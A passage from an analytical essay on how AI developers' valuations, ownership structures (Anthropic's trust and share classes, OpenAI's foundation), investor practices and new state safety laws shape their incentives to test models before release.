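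Sincere belief can explain this mixture too. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer that puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80 percent if it moves fast itself and 60 percent if a less careful rival does. It makes sense for such a developer to ask everyone to slow down but not to stop alone. Amodei's stated reasons are similar. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

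This reasoning is weak because every developer can apply it to itself. If three companies each believe that they are the careful one, all three will race, and at least two of them are wrong. The belief deserves particular suspicion when it also makes the people who hold it very rich. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but expects the worst outcomes from a race for market share and investors' money, whatever the competitors believe. The valuation may therefore influence managers partly by making it comfortable for them to believe that moving fast is safe when they do it.

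Amodei argues that competition can also make AI companies more responsible. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" is plausible for hiring, because AI researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks that a race to the top does little good if even the leading company's standards are too low.

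### Does profit make a company more careful?

If valuing start-ups on their potential causes safety shortcuts, a developer with large profits from other business should take fewer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and did not need a funding round or an impressive demonstration to pay its bills.

In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report, then published one about three weeks later. It said the release had been experimental. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it had kept its commitments.

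OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, because it didn't consider the model a frontier system, and xAI released Grok 4 without one that July. Google was profitable, OpenAI depended on investors and xAI was under one man's control, yet all three did much the same thing within four months. Anthropic, which also depended on investors, published a long report with Claude Opus 4 in May. Judging by this one practice, competition explains the missing reports better than profits do, and the start-ups differed from one another more than they differed from Google.

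In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI. A year later, Anthropic accepted a costly fight with the government over similar limits, even though its valuation depended far more on future growth than Google's did.

The comparison with Google shows that profits are not enough to keep a developer from rushing, but it is imperfect. Google has its own reasons to hurry, because its profits come mainly from advertising next to search results and chatbots threaten that business. Its share price also partly reflects investors' hopes about AI. Publishing a report a few weeks late is a small shortcut, and it is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone tested the model.

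In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had come out against slowing down. The AI developers had very different finances and owners but asked for the same thing, which would make sense if each was afraid of being the only one to stop.

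## Charters, trusts and share classes that protect a mission

A developer that is afraid to slow down when its competitors don't can decide in advance who inside the company has the power to slow it down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written this into charters and share terms. Courts enforce these documents, and managers can't rewrite them a week before a launch as they can a safety policy.

### The public benefit corporation

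Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a stated purpose besides profit. Both are registered in Delaware, where the law requires directors of such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

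Directors of an ordinary company have a lot of freedom, but they must be able to claim that a decision will eventually benefit shareholders. The founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, tried to protect its public-spirited culture from eBay, a large shareholder. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down part of their defences because directors of a for-profit company can't openly pursue something other than value for its shareholders.

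The two months of testing would have cost Tarnwood $40 million and prevented $80 million in expected damage, of which Tarnwood would have borne only $16 million. Directors of an ordinary company would need some further benefit to shareholders, such as a better reputation, to justify the delay. If Tarnwood were a public benefit corporation, its directors could also count the $64 million in damage to others.

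They could also decide not to. Delaware law protects their decision if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and reached a result that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. After reading the same test results, one board could delay the model and another could release it, and both would have obeyed the law.

Few people can sue directors over how they balance competing interests. Delaware allows such lawsuits only from shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's valuation in the spring of 2026, 2 percent was about $19 billion. At the listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, and many employees probably own more than that. The listing therefore made the directors' duty to balance those interests much easier to enforce. But shareholders usually gain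 from a higher share price, so they have little reason to sue for more caution. Somebody harmed by a model can sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to consider it.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status by May 2024, and the public found out more than a year later.

### Anthropic's trust and its founder share

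Since the law leaves so much to directors, it matters who chooses them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic, the trustees own none of its shares and receive none of its profits, so they lose no money from a delay. The seven founders control the election of the other three.

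Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
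| T | The trust | Elects four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote however much more stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the vote. Each could give away 98 percent of their equity and still keep a say. As at Tarnwood, with a smaller stake the founders would lose less money by being either cautious or careless.

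If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so the public can decide the matter. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will otherwise rarely change a result.

Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, which slows any attempt to take over the board. The trust's share has no expiry date. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share could still elect only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

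Shares with extra votes are no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites the finance scholar Jay Ritter's finding that 41 percent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had them, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies that listed with such shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control hasn't kept shareholders from doing well, although the most promising companies may also be the ones whose founders can insist on it. Returns also don't measure harm to outsiders. The trust is the more unusual part of Anthropic's structure because it lets people with no shares choose most of the directors.

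### Who sits on the trust and the board

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When it was published, four of the five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust is "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

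Much the same is true of the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines approved, which is useful experience for judging whether a product is safe enough to sell. But he and Liddell will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a test was thorough.

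The trust has also been slow to use its power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set out a plan for the trustees to choose a growing share of the board and eventually most of it. They reached a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that they had appointed Narasimhan. A month later another of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so for more than four months he could have carried a vote against all the trust's directors. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

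### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $2 billion a month, and its safety researchers ask for three more months of tests. If Amodei agrees, shareholders can do very little about the lost $6 billion. They can't replace a director against the founders' wishes, and the directors may lawfully put public safety ahead of the money.

If Amodei wants to release the model, the researchers need support from someone above him. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says he has seen nothing explicit in Anthropic's documents that reserves such decisions for the board, so the managers would probably decide first. Trustees get the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release and could notice a problem, but they can't order a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals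 who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

The four directors they elect do have that authority. If all four agree, they can order the tests or dismiss Amodei. If they won't, the trustees can replace them, provided the trustees find willing people before the launch.

| Who | Power over the decision | Limit on that power |
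|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Probably decides first | The board can overrule or dismiss him |
| The trust's four directors | Can order a delay or a release | All four must agree if the other three object |
| Trustees | Can replace those four directors | Can't give orders to managers |
| Founders as shareholders | Can elect three directors | Three votes out of seven |
| Employees | Can refuse to work or threaten to leave | No vote on releases |
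| Public shareholders | Can sell their shares or sue | Can't outvote the founders |

Anthropic's structure protects a cautious manager from investors very well, but it is less reliable at forcing caution on an unwilling one. That would take four directors who are well informed, agree with each other and act quickly. They would also need the staff to stay, which OpenAI's directors could not ensure when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

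### How the trust could end

The founders have another way to win such a dispute, which is to get rid of the trust.

Anthropic's lawyers gave shareholders a way out of the trust from the beginning, to protect them from bad trustees. They explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Critics thought this gave investors far too much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. As of June 2026, investors with a large enough majority could still terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026).

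The listing changed who can dissolve the trust. NPR reports that doing so now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block it.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law scholar, thinks Anthropic's founders and employees might want the same thing in a fight over whether to hold back a very advanced model. He told NPR they could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting the two groups together overrule the trust. Both men treat the employees' votes as necessary, so the founders' 50.1 percent is presumably not enough by itself, and ending the trust may be one of the limited matters on which Class E shares carry votes.

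Founders and staff share a financial interest because both own large stakes in the company. If a long delay cut the share price by 10 percent, each founder's stake of more than $20 billion would shrink by about $2 billion, though $1.6 billion of that would have gone to other people under the pledge.

Still, the alliance would be hard to form. All seven founders would have to agree to abolish, in front of customers and regulators, a safeguard that they created and advertised, and many employees joined because of the mission. The possibility that Tallarita raises may matter more as a threat, because trustees who know that the founders and staff could remove them may avoid a confrontation without outsiders ever hearing of it.

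Amodei has answered concerns about commercial pressure with a general promise not to bend to it. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says that its plans for a future without the trust's present share preserve flexibility. Even without that share, directors would have to follow the public benefit purpose. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a trust that nobody could change would be dangerous in the hands of bad trustees. But Amodei's promise is about his intentions, so it doesn't address Tallarita's point about what the rules allow. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), thinks the public can only choose whether to trust the founders and trustees to weigh society's interests properly.

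Outsiders have had trouble checking the rules. In October, loops complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trustees can appoint.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders pressing it for profit. Four years later it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

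In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit would mainly do charitable work. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

The attorneys general accepted a different plan that October. The business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The terms also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial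 interests, when deciding on safety and security.

As written, OpenAI's terms are stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh profit against safety, which OpenAI's directors can't do, and Anthropic's trustees have no power of their own to stop a release. OpenAI's managers and investors also can't change the agreement alone, because it involves public officials.

Altman or his designee makes the initial decision on whether to release a model, after an internal group has assessed the risks and recommended safeguards, so the committee has to notice a bad decision and step in. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", although she prefers the agreement to OpenAI's earlier proposals. Unlike Anthropic's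 trust, the foundation also has a financial interest in the company it oversees. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the agreement, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value reduces what the foundation can give away.

OpenAI has taken some steps to keep the two boards separate. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, became a director of the foundation in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

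One observer told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. That would be a clear case of a valuation weakening a safeguard, but OpenAI has postponed its listing and the terms remain in force.

### Amoral drift

A company can lose its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens, "amoral drift", in a 2017 article on what companies owe their shareholders.

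Suppose a million people each own one $100 share in a factory that does not pollute, and each would give up $20 to keep it clean. A buyer who plans to pollute offers $110 a share. The owners would reject the sale in a vote, but the buyer approaches each of them separately. Each owner knows that one share in a million won't decide who controls the factory, so refusing means giving up $10 without keeping it clean. Most of them sell, and the factory starts polluting, which the owners would have paid to prevent.

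Hart and Zingales wanted shareholders to vote on company policies, because voting would give them a reason to think about how those policies affect others. Anthropic prevents drift from its mission differently, by ensuring that a buyer of its public shares cannot gain a majority of the votes or of the board seats. Its shareholders may want more safety than its managers do, but they cannot require it by vote.

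Something similar can happen among employees. A researcher who thinks a test is too short may reason that one objection won't stop the launch but could harm her career. If fifty colleagues reason the same way and keep quiet, managers will conclude that nobody is worried.

Growth can also change a company even if nobody there changes their mind. Suppose Tarnwood starts with 50 people who would all refuse to work on an unsafe release, then hires 4,950 more, of whom one in five would refuse. Even if all of the original 50 stayed, only about 21 percent of the staff would refuse.

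Anthropic has grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two people familiar with the company who say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety and joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. When people like him leave, the remaining staff become less likely to object.

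Five anonymous accounts and one resignation can't show how far Anthropic's culture has shifted. Some of its old allies may also have turned against it because AI became more dangerous, while the company's values stayed the same. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and wants AI developers to compete on safety. Whether or not the culture has shifted, the trust can't do much about cultural drift. Although trustees can replace a director in a day, they can't easily find out which objections employees have stopped making.

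### Pressures that the structures leave in place

The trust and the founder share prevent investors from using their votes to punish caution, and the trust gives outsiders some power over the founders. But Anthropic's valuation, computing bills and employees' fortunes are as large as they would be with ordinary shares. Its competitors can still release a model while it waits, and most of the harm from an accident would still fall on other people. The structures also don't open its safety tests to the public.

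Neither company has disclosed a case in which these bodies overruled managers on safety. Amodei himself announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, and there is no public sign that the trust demanded it. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release, but would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

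A power may work even if nobody has visibly used it. Managers who know that a committee can stop a release have a reason to fix problems before the committee sees them, and they may prefer to present a delay as their own decision. But outsiders would also see no use of the power if the trustees and the committee had never objected to anything, or had objected and lost.

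## Duties for boards, investors and regulators

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee exist because those companies agreed to have them. Investors and lawmakers can require safeguards without relying on a company's goodwill. Investors can set conditions before they invest, and lawmakers can impose duties on every developer at once.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Main cost | Evidence |
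|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control of the board | Founder control | Slower decisions | Statistics on fraud |
| Fewer investors, plainer share terms | Weak oversight, reasons to gamble | A lower price for the shares | Weaker statistics on fraud |
| Pay that doesn't follow the valuation | The pressure of a high price | Cash | Indirect |
| Checks on safety before investing | Opacity | Founders may pick a less curious investor | Single cases |
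| Public accounts for large private companies | Opacity about money | Rivals learn more | Mostly reasoning |
| State safety laws | Opacity about safety | Audits and paperwork | Too new to judge |
| Liability and insurance | Harm that falls on others | Premiums, lawsuits | Reasoning and other industries |

### Who sits on the board

The best argument for shared control is the finding by Dyck and colleagues that fraud is more likely to begin under founder-controlled boards. Tarnwood could give two of its five board seats to the founders and two to investors, and have the two groups choose the fifth director together. Founders who wanted to shorten a safety test would then have to persuade at least one director who doesn't owe them the job. The drawback is that the board might also reject a brilliant plan because it looks foolish.

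Independent directors need accurate information as well as a vote. Helen Toner said that Sam Altman had described OpenAI's safety processes inaccurately, so the board couldn't judge them. Tarnwood's directors could avoid this by hearing from the head of safety before every release, without the founders in the room. They can't leave safety oversight to investors, who also stand to gain from a rushed launch if success would be valuable enough.

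Investors also tend to watch companies less well during booms. Pollman cites a study of fraud around stock market listings, in which venture-backed companies were less likely than others to commit fraud when investors were gloomy about an industry, but more likely when investors were enthusiastic, as AI investors are in 2026.

The risk of being sued gives investors a reason to take more care. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026) describes research by Abe Cable and Emily Strauss, who found that about a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. Towards the end of that period, nearly 40 percent of the suits alleged a breach of the duties that directors and controlling owners owe to a company. But plaintiffs look for defendants who can pay, so a cautious fund might refuse board seats and watch its companies less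 closely.

### Simpler cap tables and different pay

Fraud was also more common at companies with many investors. Tarnwood could pool its small investors in a single fund and make one lead investor responsible for checking the accounts on everybody's behalf. It could also sell shares without a liquidation preference, which would remove one of the founders' reasons to gamble.

Investors would pay less for such shares. In the earlier example of two possible sales, Tarnwood was really worth $1 billion, and the Series B investors paid $64 a share because their preference protected them. Without it, they would have paid $48. To raise the same $250 million, Tarnwood would have had to sell them a quarter of the company instead of a fifth, and the founders' stake would have been 38 percent instead of 41, but the announced valuation would have been correct. A developer that needs tens of billions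 of dollars may not be able to be so selective about its investors or terms.

Pay is easier to change, at least for the people who run the tests. Tarnwood could give its head of safety a higher salary instead of options, so that an alarming result before a funding round wouldn't cost that person money. Any bonus should reward finishing the planned tests, because a bonus for clean results would reward finding no problems. The evidence for changing pay is indirect, since Jensen's comparison of chief executives' options couldn't show that other forms of pay would have kept the executives honest.

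### Questions before investing

A venture firm usually examines a company's finances and technology before it invests. It could examine safety in the same way, by asking for the test records, checking their dates and talking to the testers privately.

Checking how a company tested its model can pay for itself. After a clean result, the chance that Tarnwood's model has a dangerous flaw is 2.4 percent if the company ran its six-week test and 15 percent if it stopped after two weeks. Suppose a flaw would cost Tarnwood $200 million. Stopping early then adds about $25 million to the company's expected loss, and an investor who owns a fifth of the company bears about $5 million of that. That investor could sensibly spend $500,000 to find out which test Tarnwood ran, then insist on the longer one or a lower price.

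A popular founder can choose a different investor. Many venture firms declined to invest in Theranos because Elizabeth Holmes wouldn't explain the technology, which saved their money but didn't protect patients.

If enough investors insisted on the same checks, founders could not avoid them by raising money elsewhere. Voluntary pledges are one attempt to bring this about. In November 2023, about 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed commitments drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to encourage the start-ups they back to forecast the risks of their AI, test it and be open about it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund published similar expectations that year for the companies it invests in. A firm that ignores such a pledge faces no penalty. In the survey by Bessen and colleagues, many of the start-ups with ethical principles had never given up anything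 to follow them, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary pledges work.

### What private companies could publish

Pollman's main proposal is for the SEC to bring more cases against private companies. The commission can act where investors can't, because it doesn't have to show that anybody relied on a lie or lost money. In a 2016 speech at Stanford, its chair told start-ups to improve their disclosure and governance. So few cases followed that, in Pollman's view, the warning came to sound empty. She wants enforcement to grow with the private market and to continue through booms.

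She also gives the case for keeping things as they are. Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and can bear the loss. More lawsuits would make insurance more expensive, and a court might mistake an honest failure for a lie. Some overconfidence may even be good for society, since the bubble of the late 1990s lost investors a lot of money but also paid for much of the early internet. These points are convincing for venture funds, but not for employees, who can't spread their risk across many start-ups, or for patients who receive false test results.

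The law could also require companies to report publicly once they reach a certain size. American law now bases this requirement on the number of registered shareholders, which companies can easily manipulate. Pollman discusses proposals to use a company's total value or the trading volume of its shares instead. Congress could, for example, require any company with an announced valuation above $10 billion to publish audited accounts every year. Under that rule, SSI would have had to publish accounts since 2025, and Anthropic since long before its prospectus. Tarnwood and nearly all other start-ups would be exempt. Founders would also have a new reason not to exaggerate their valuation, because announcing one above the threshold would oblige them to publish their accounts.

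The accounts would show how fast SSI spends money, though not whether its research works. They would also help rivals, and frequent reports might encourage the short-term habits that researchers have found in listed companies. Pollman thought in 2020 that people knew too little about fraud in private companies to justify a bold change of this kind. Dyck and colleagues have since counted the known cases, and they argue that regulators may need better information and more resources if fraud is excessive.

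Some smaller changes would add little burden. Pollman suggests that chief executives and finance chiefs certify the figures they give investors, as their counterparts at listed companies already must. Platforms where people trade private shares could require basic financial information from a company before allowing trades in its shares, and report those trades to the SEC.

She also cites a proposal to tell each employee what they would receive in several possible sales of the company. At Tarnwood, an employee with 10,000 options to buy shares at $40 would learn that the options are worth nothing in any sale below about $875 million, because investors receive their preference first. Someone who knew only the announced price of $64 a share would expect $240,000.

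### A prospectus for everybody else

Pollman's proposals are about money, and Tarnwood's customers would not have learned about the two-week test under any of them. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm other people. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served those its conduct affects, but he objects that Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results.

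In the new document, the company would have to state who checks the AI's work in practice, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti thinks shareholders need to know this too. If a model saves an office worker 30 minutes on each case but checking its answer properly takes 20, the worker saves only 10 minutes. Customers who skip the checks will think they are saving the full 30 minutes until the mistakes are discovered.

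Anthropic's prospectus is already 240,000 words long, so few people may read such a statement. A few readers are enough if they understand it and the company cares what they think. Researchers who read the fine print made Anthropic reveal its hidden safeguard, but they had a specific fact to object to. General warnings would be useless even to experts. They could compare companies if each statement gave specific figures, such as the share of the model's errors that human checkers caught.

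Companies also have a legal reason to be vague about AI risks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about them "may be used against us in litigation". If all developers had a duty to disclose these risks, the frankest would at least not be alone in taking that legal risk.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish some of what they used to publish voluntarily. California passed SB 53 in 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315 (*Public Act 104-0538*).

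California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Illinois follows California's approach. Most of the duties in these states' laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

Under California and New York law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human control, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property.

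| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model no later than the day they release it. In 2025, Google and xAI published safety reports weeks after releasing the models. That delay would now be illegal in California for models above the threshold.

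Developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Their published frameworks must cover the risks of internal use and explain how the developers protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. These duties matter because customers and outside testers never see such models. The summaries are confidential, so the public has to trust officials to understand them and react.

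A company can still change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under these laws, a developer could do the same and explain the change three weeks after the launch. None of the laws sets a standard for how safe a model must be. Because a developer can violate only the commitments it has made, it also has a reason to commit to little.

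**Whistleblowers.** California bars developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the report contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained. These rules would not cover an engineer who objects to a tool for making fake sexual pictures, because the harm isn't catastrophic in the legal sense, but other whistleblower laws might.

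*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that only Illinois requires audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors get access to the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with secrets removed, within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework. They could catch a company that promised a six-week test and stopped after two weeks, but a company that promised two weeks and ran two weeks would pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee auditing organisations.

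An analysis by the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53 and several technology industry groups among its opponents. Such laws place little burden on small firms, despite a common objection that they do, because few companies can afford to train a model large enough to be covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of such models at only a handful, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

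Developers would gain little by moving their offices somewhere with weaker rules, because the laws also cover developers elsewhere whose models people in these states can use. The three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates reported by Dougherty (2026), and a company would be reluctant to lose that business. Developers can more easily move models they use only internally. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it doesn't cover a model that a developer trains and uses only in Texas.

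SSI has no revenue, so it falls below the revenue threshold for large developers under these laws, even though investors have valued it at $32 billion. If it trains a frontier model, it must report serious incidents and may not lie about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or be audited. The laws therefore place the fewest duties on the company whose valuation depends most on potential. A threshold that counted valuation or spending on computing power as well as revenue would fix this without burdening Tarnwood.

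### What a fine is worth

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers cut these from $10 million and $30 million in an amendment that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also has civil penalties, including for developers that skip the audit.

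Anthropic's third-quarter sales were $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Delaying a new model doesn't stop those sales, because customers keep using the older ones. But if the new model would add 10 percent to sales, a month's delay would cost about $570 million. At $1 million per violation, California would have to find 570 violations to make breaking the rules as expensive as waiting.

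A fine also has to be large enough to change what competitors do. When Tarnwood and its rival each chose whether to skip their tests, Tarnwood earned $40 million more by skipping them, whatever the rival did. If violators were sure to be fined, a $1 million fine would still leave a gain of $39 million, but a fine above $40 million would make testing the better choice for both companies, and each would then earn $500 million instead of $440 million. If the state caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be above $80 million. A penalty of 1 percent of yearly sales would be about $680 million at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, enough to outweigh that month's delay if the company expected the state to catch it.

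Besides the fine, a state's finding that a developer lied about safety could drive customers away and, at a listed company, lower the share price and lead to a class action. Members of the public can't sue under these laws, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule it out. Enforcement therefore depends on how active the attorneys general are. California's first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027 and may give some idea of how much the state is learning.

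### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can already pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading claims about a product, without a new AI law. If Tarnwood called a two-week test "extensive" in its advertising, the FTC could ask whether the claim misled customers about something that mattered to them.

The FTC has used its enforcement power against smaller companies. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 in 2024. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot makers to explain, among other things, how they limit harm to children.

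The FTC inquiry that began in the summer of 2026 targets the leading AI developers. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC seeks such evidence through civil investigative demands. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* explains that these work much like subpoenas and can cover documents, information and testimony.

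Investigators with these powers can learn things that no prospectus or safety report contains, such as who shortened a test and why. The FTC has not published any findings against the two companies. If it punishes only false claims about safety, a company might make fewer claims, so the power works best alongside laws that require developers to publish certain facts. A government can also use an investigation to put pressure on a company it dislikes. A court has already found that federal officials retaliated against Anthropic, so people should judge the inquiry by the evidence it produces.

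### Liability and insurance

Liability directly addresses the problem that a company's accidents mostly hurt other people. If Tarnwood had to pay for all the damage it caused, its two months of extra tests would save it more than they cost, and it would run them even if no law required them.

In practice, a company can't pay more than it has. If Tarnwood has $200 million and causes a $1 billion accident, its victims get at most a fifth of their losses. Tarnwood would bear so little of the damage that skipping the tests would again be cheaper. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm, or that better testing would have prevented it.

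High valuations help in one respect, because a company worth $1.5 trillion has far more to lose than Tarnwood and could sell shares to pay its victims. But a valuation based on future growth can disappear after a terrible accident, when the victims need the money.

Lawmakers can also weaken liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This could persuade developers to be more open, but it would also protect companies that were careless without being reckless, which may well include those that rushed a test.

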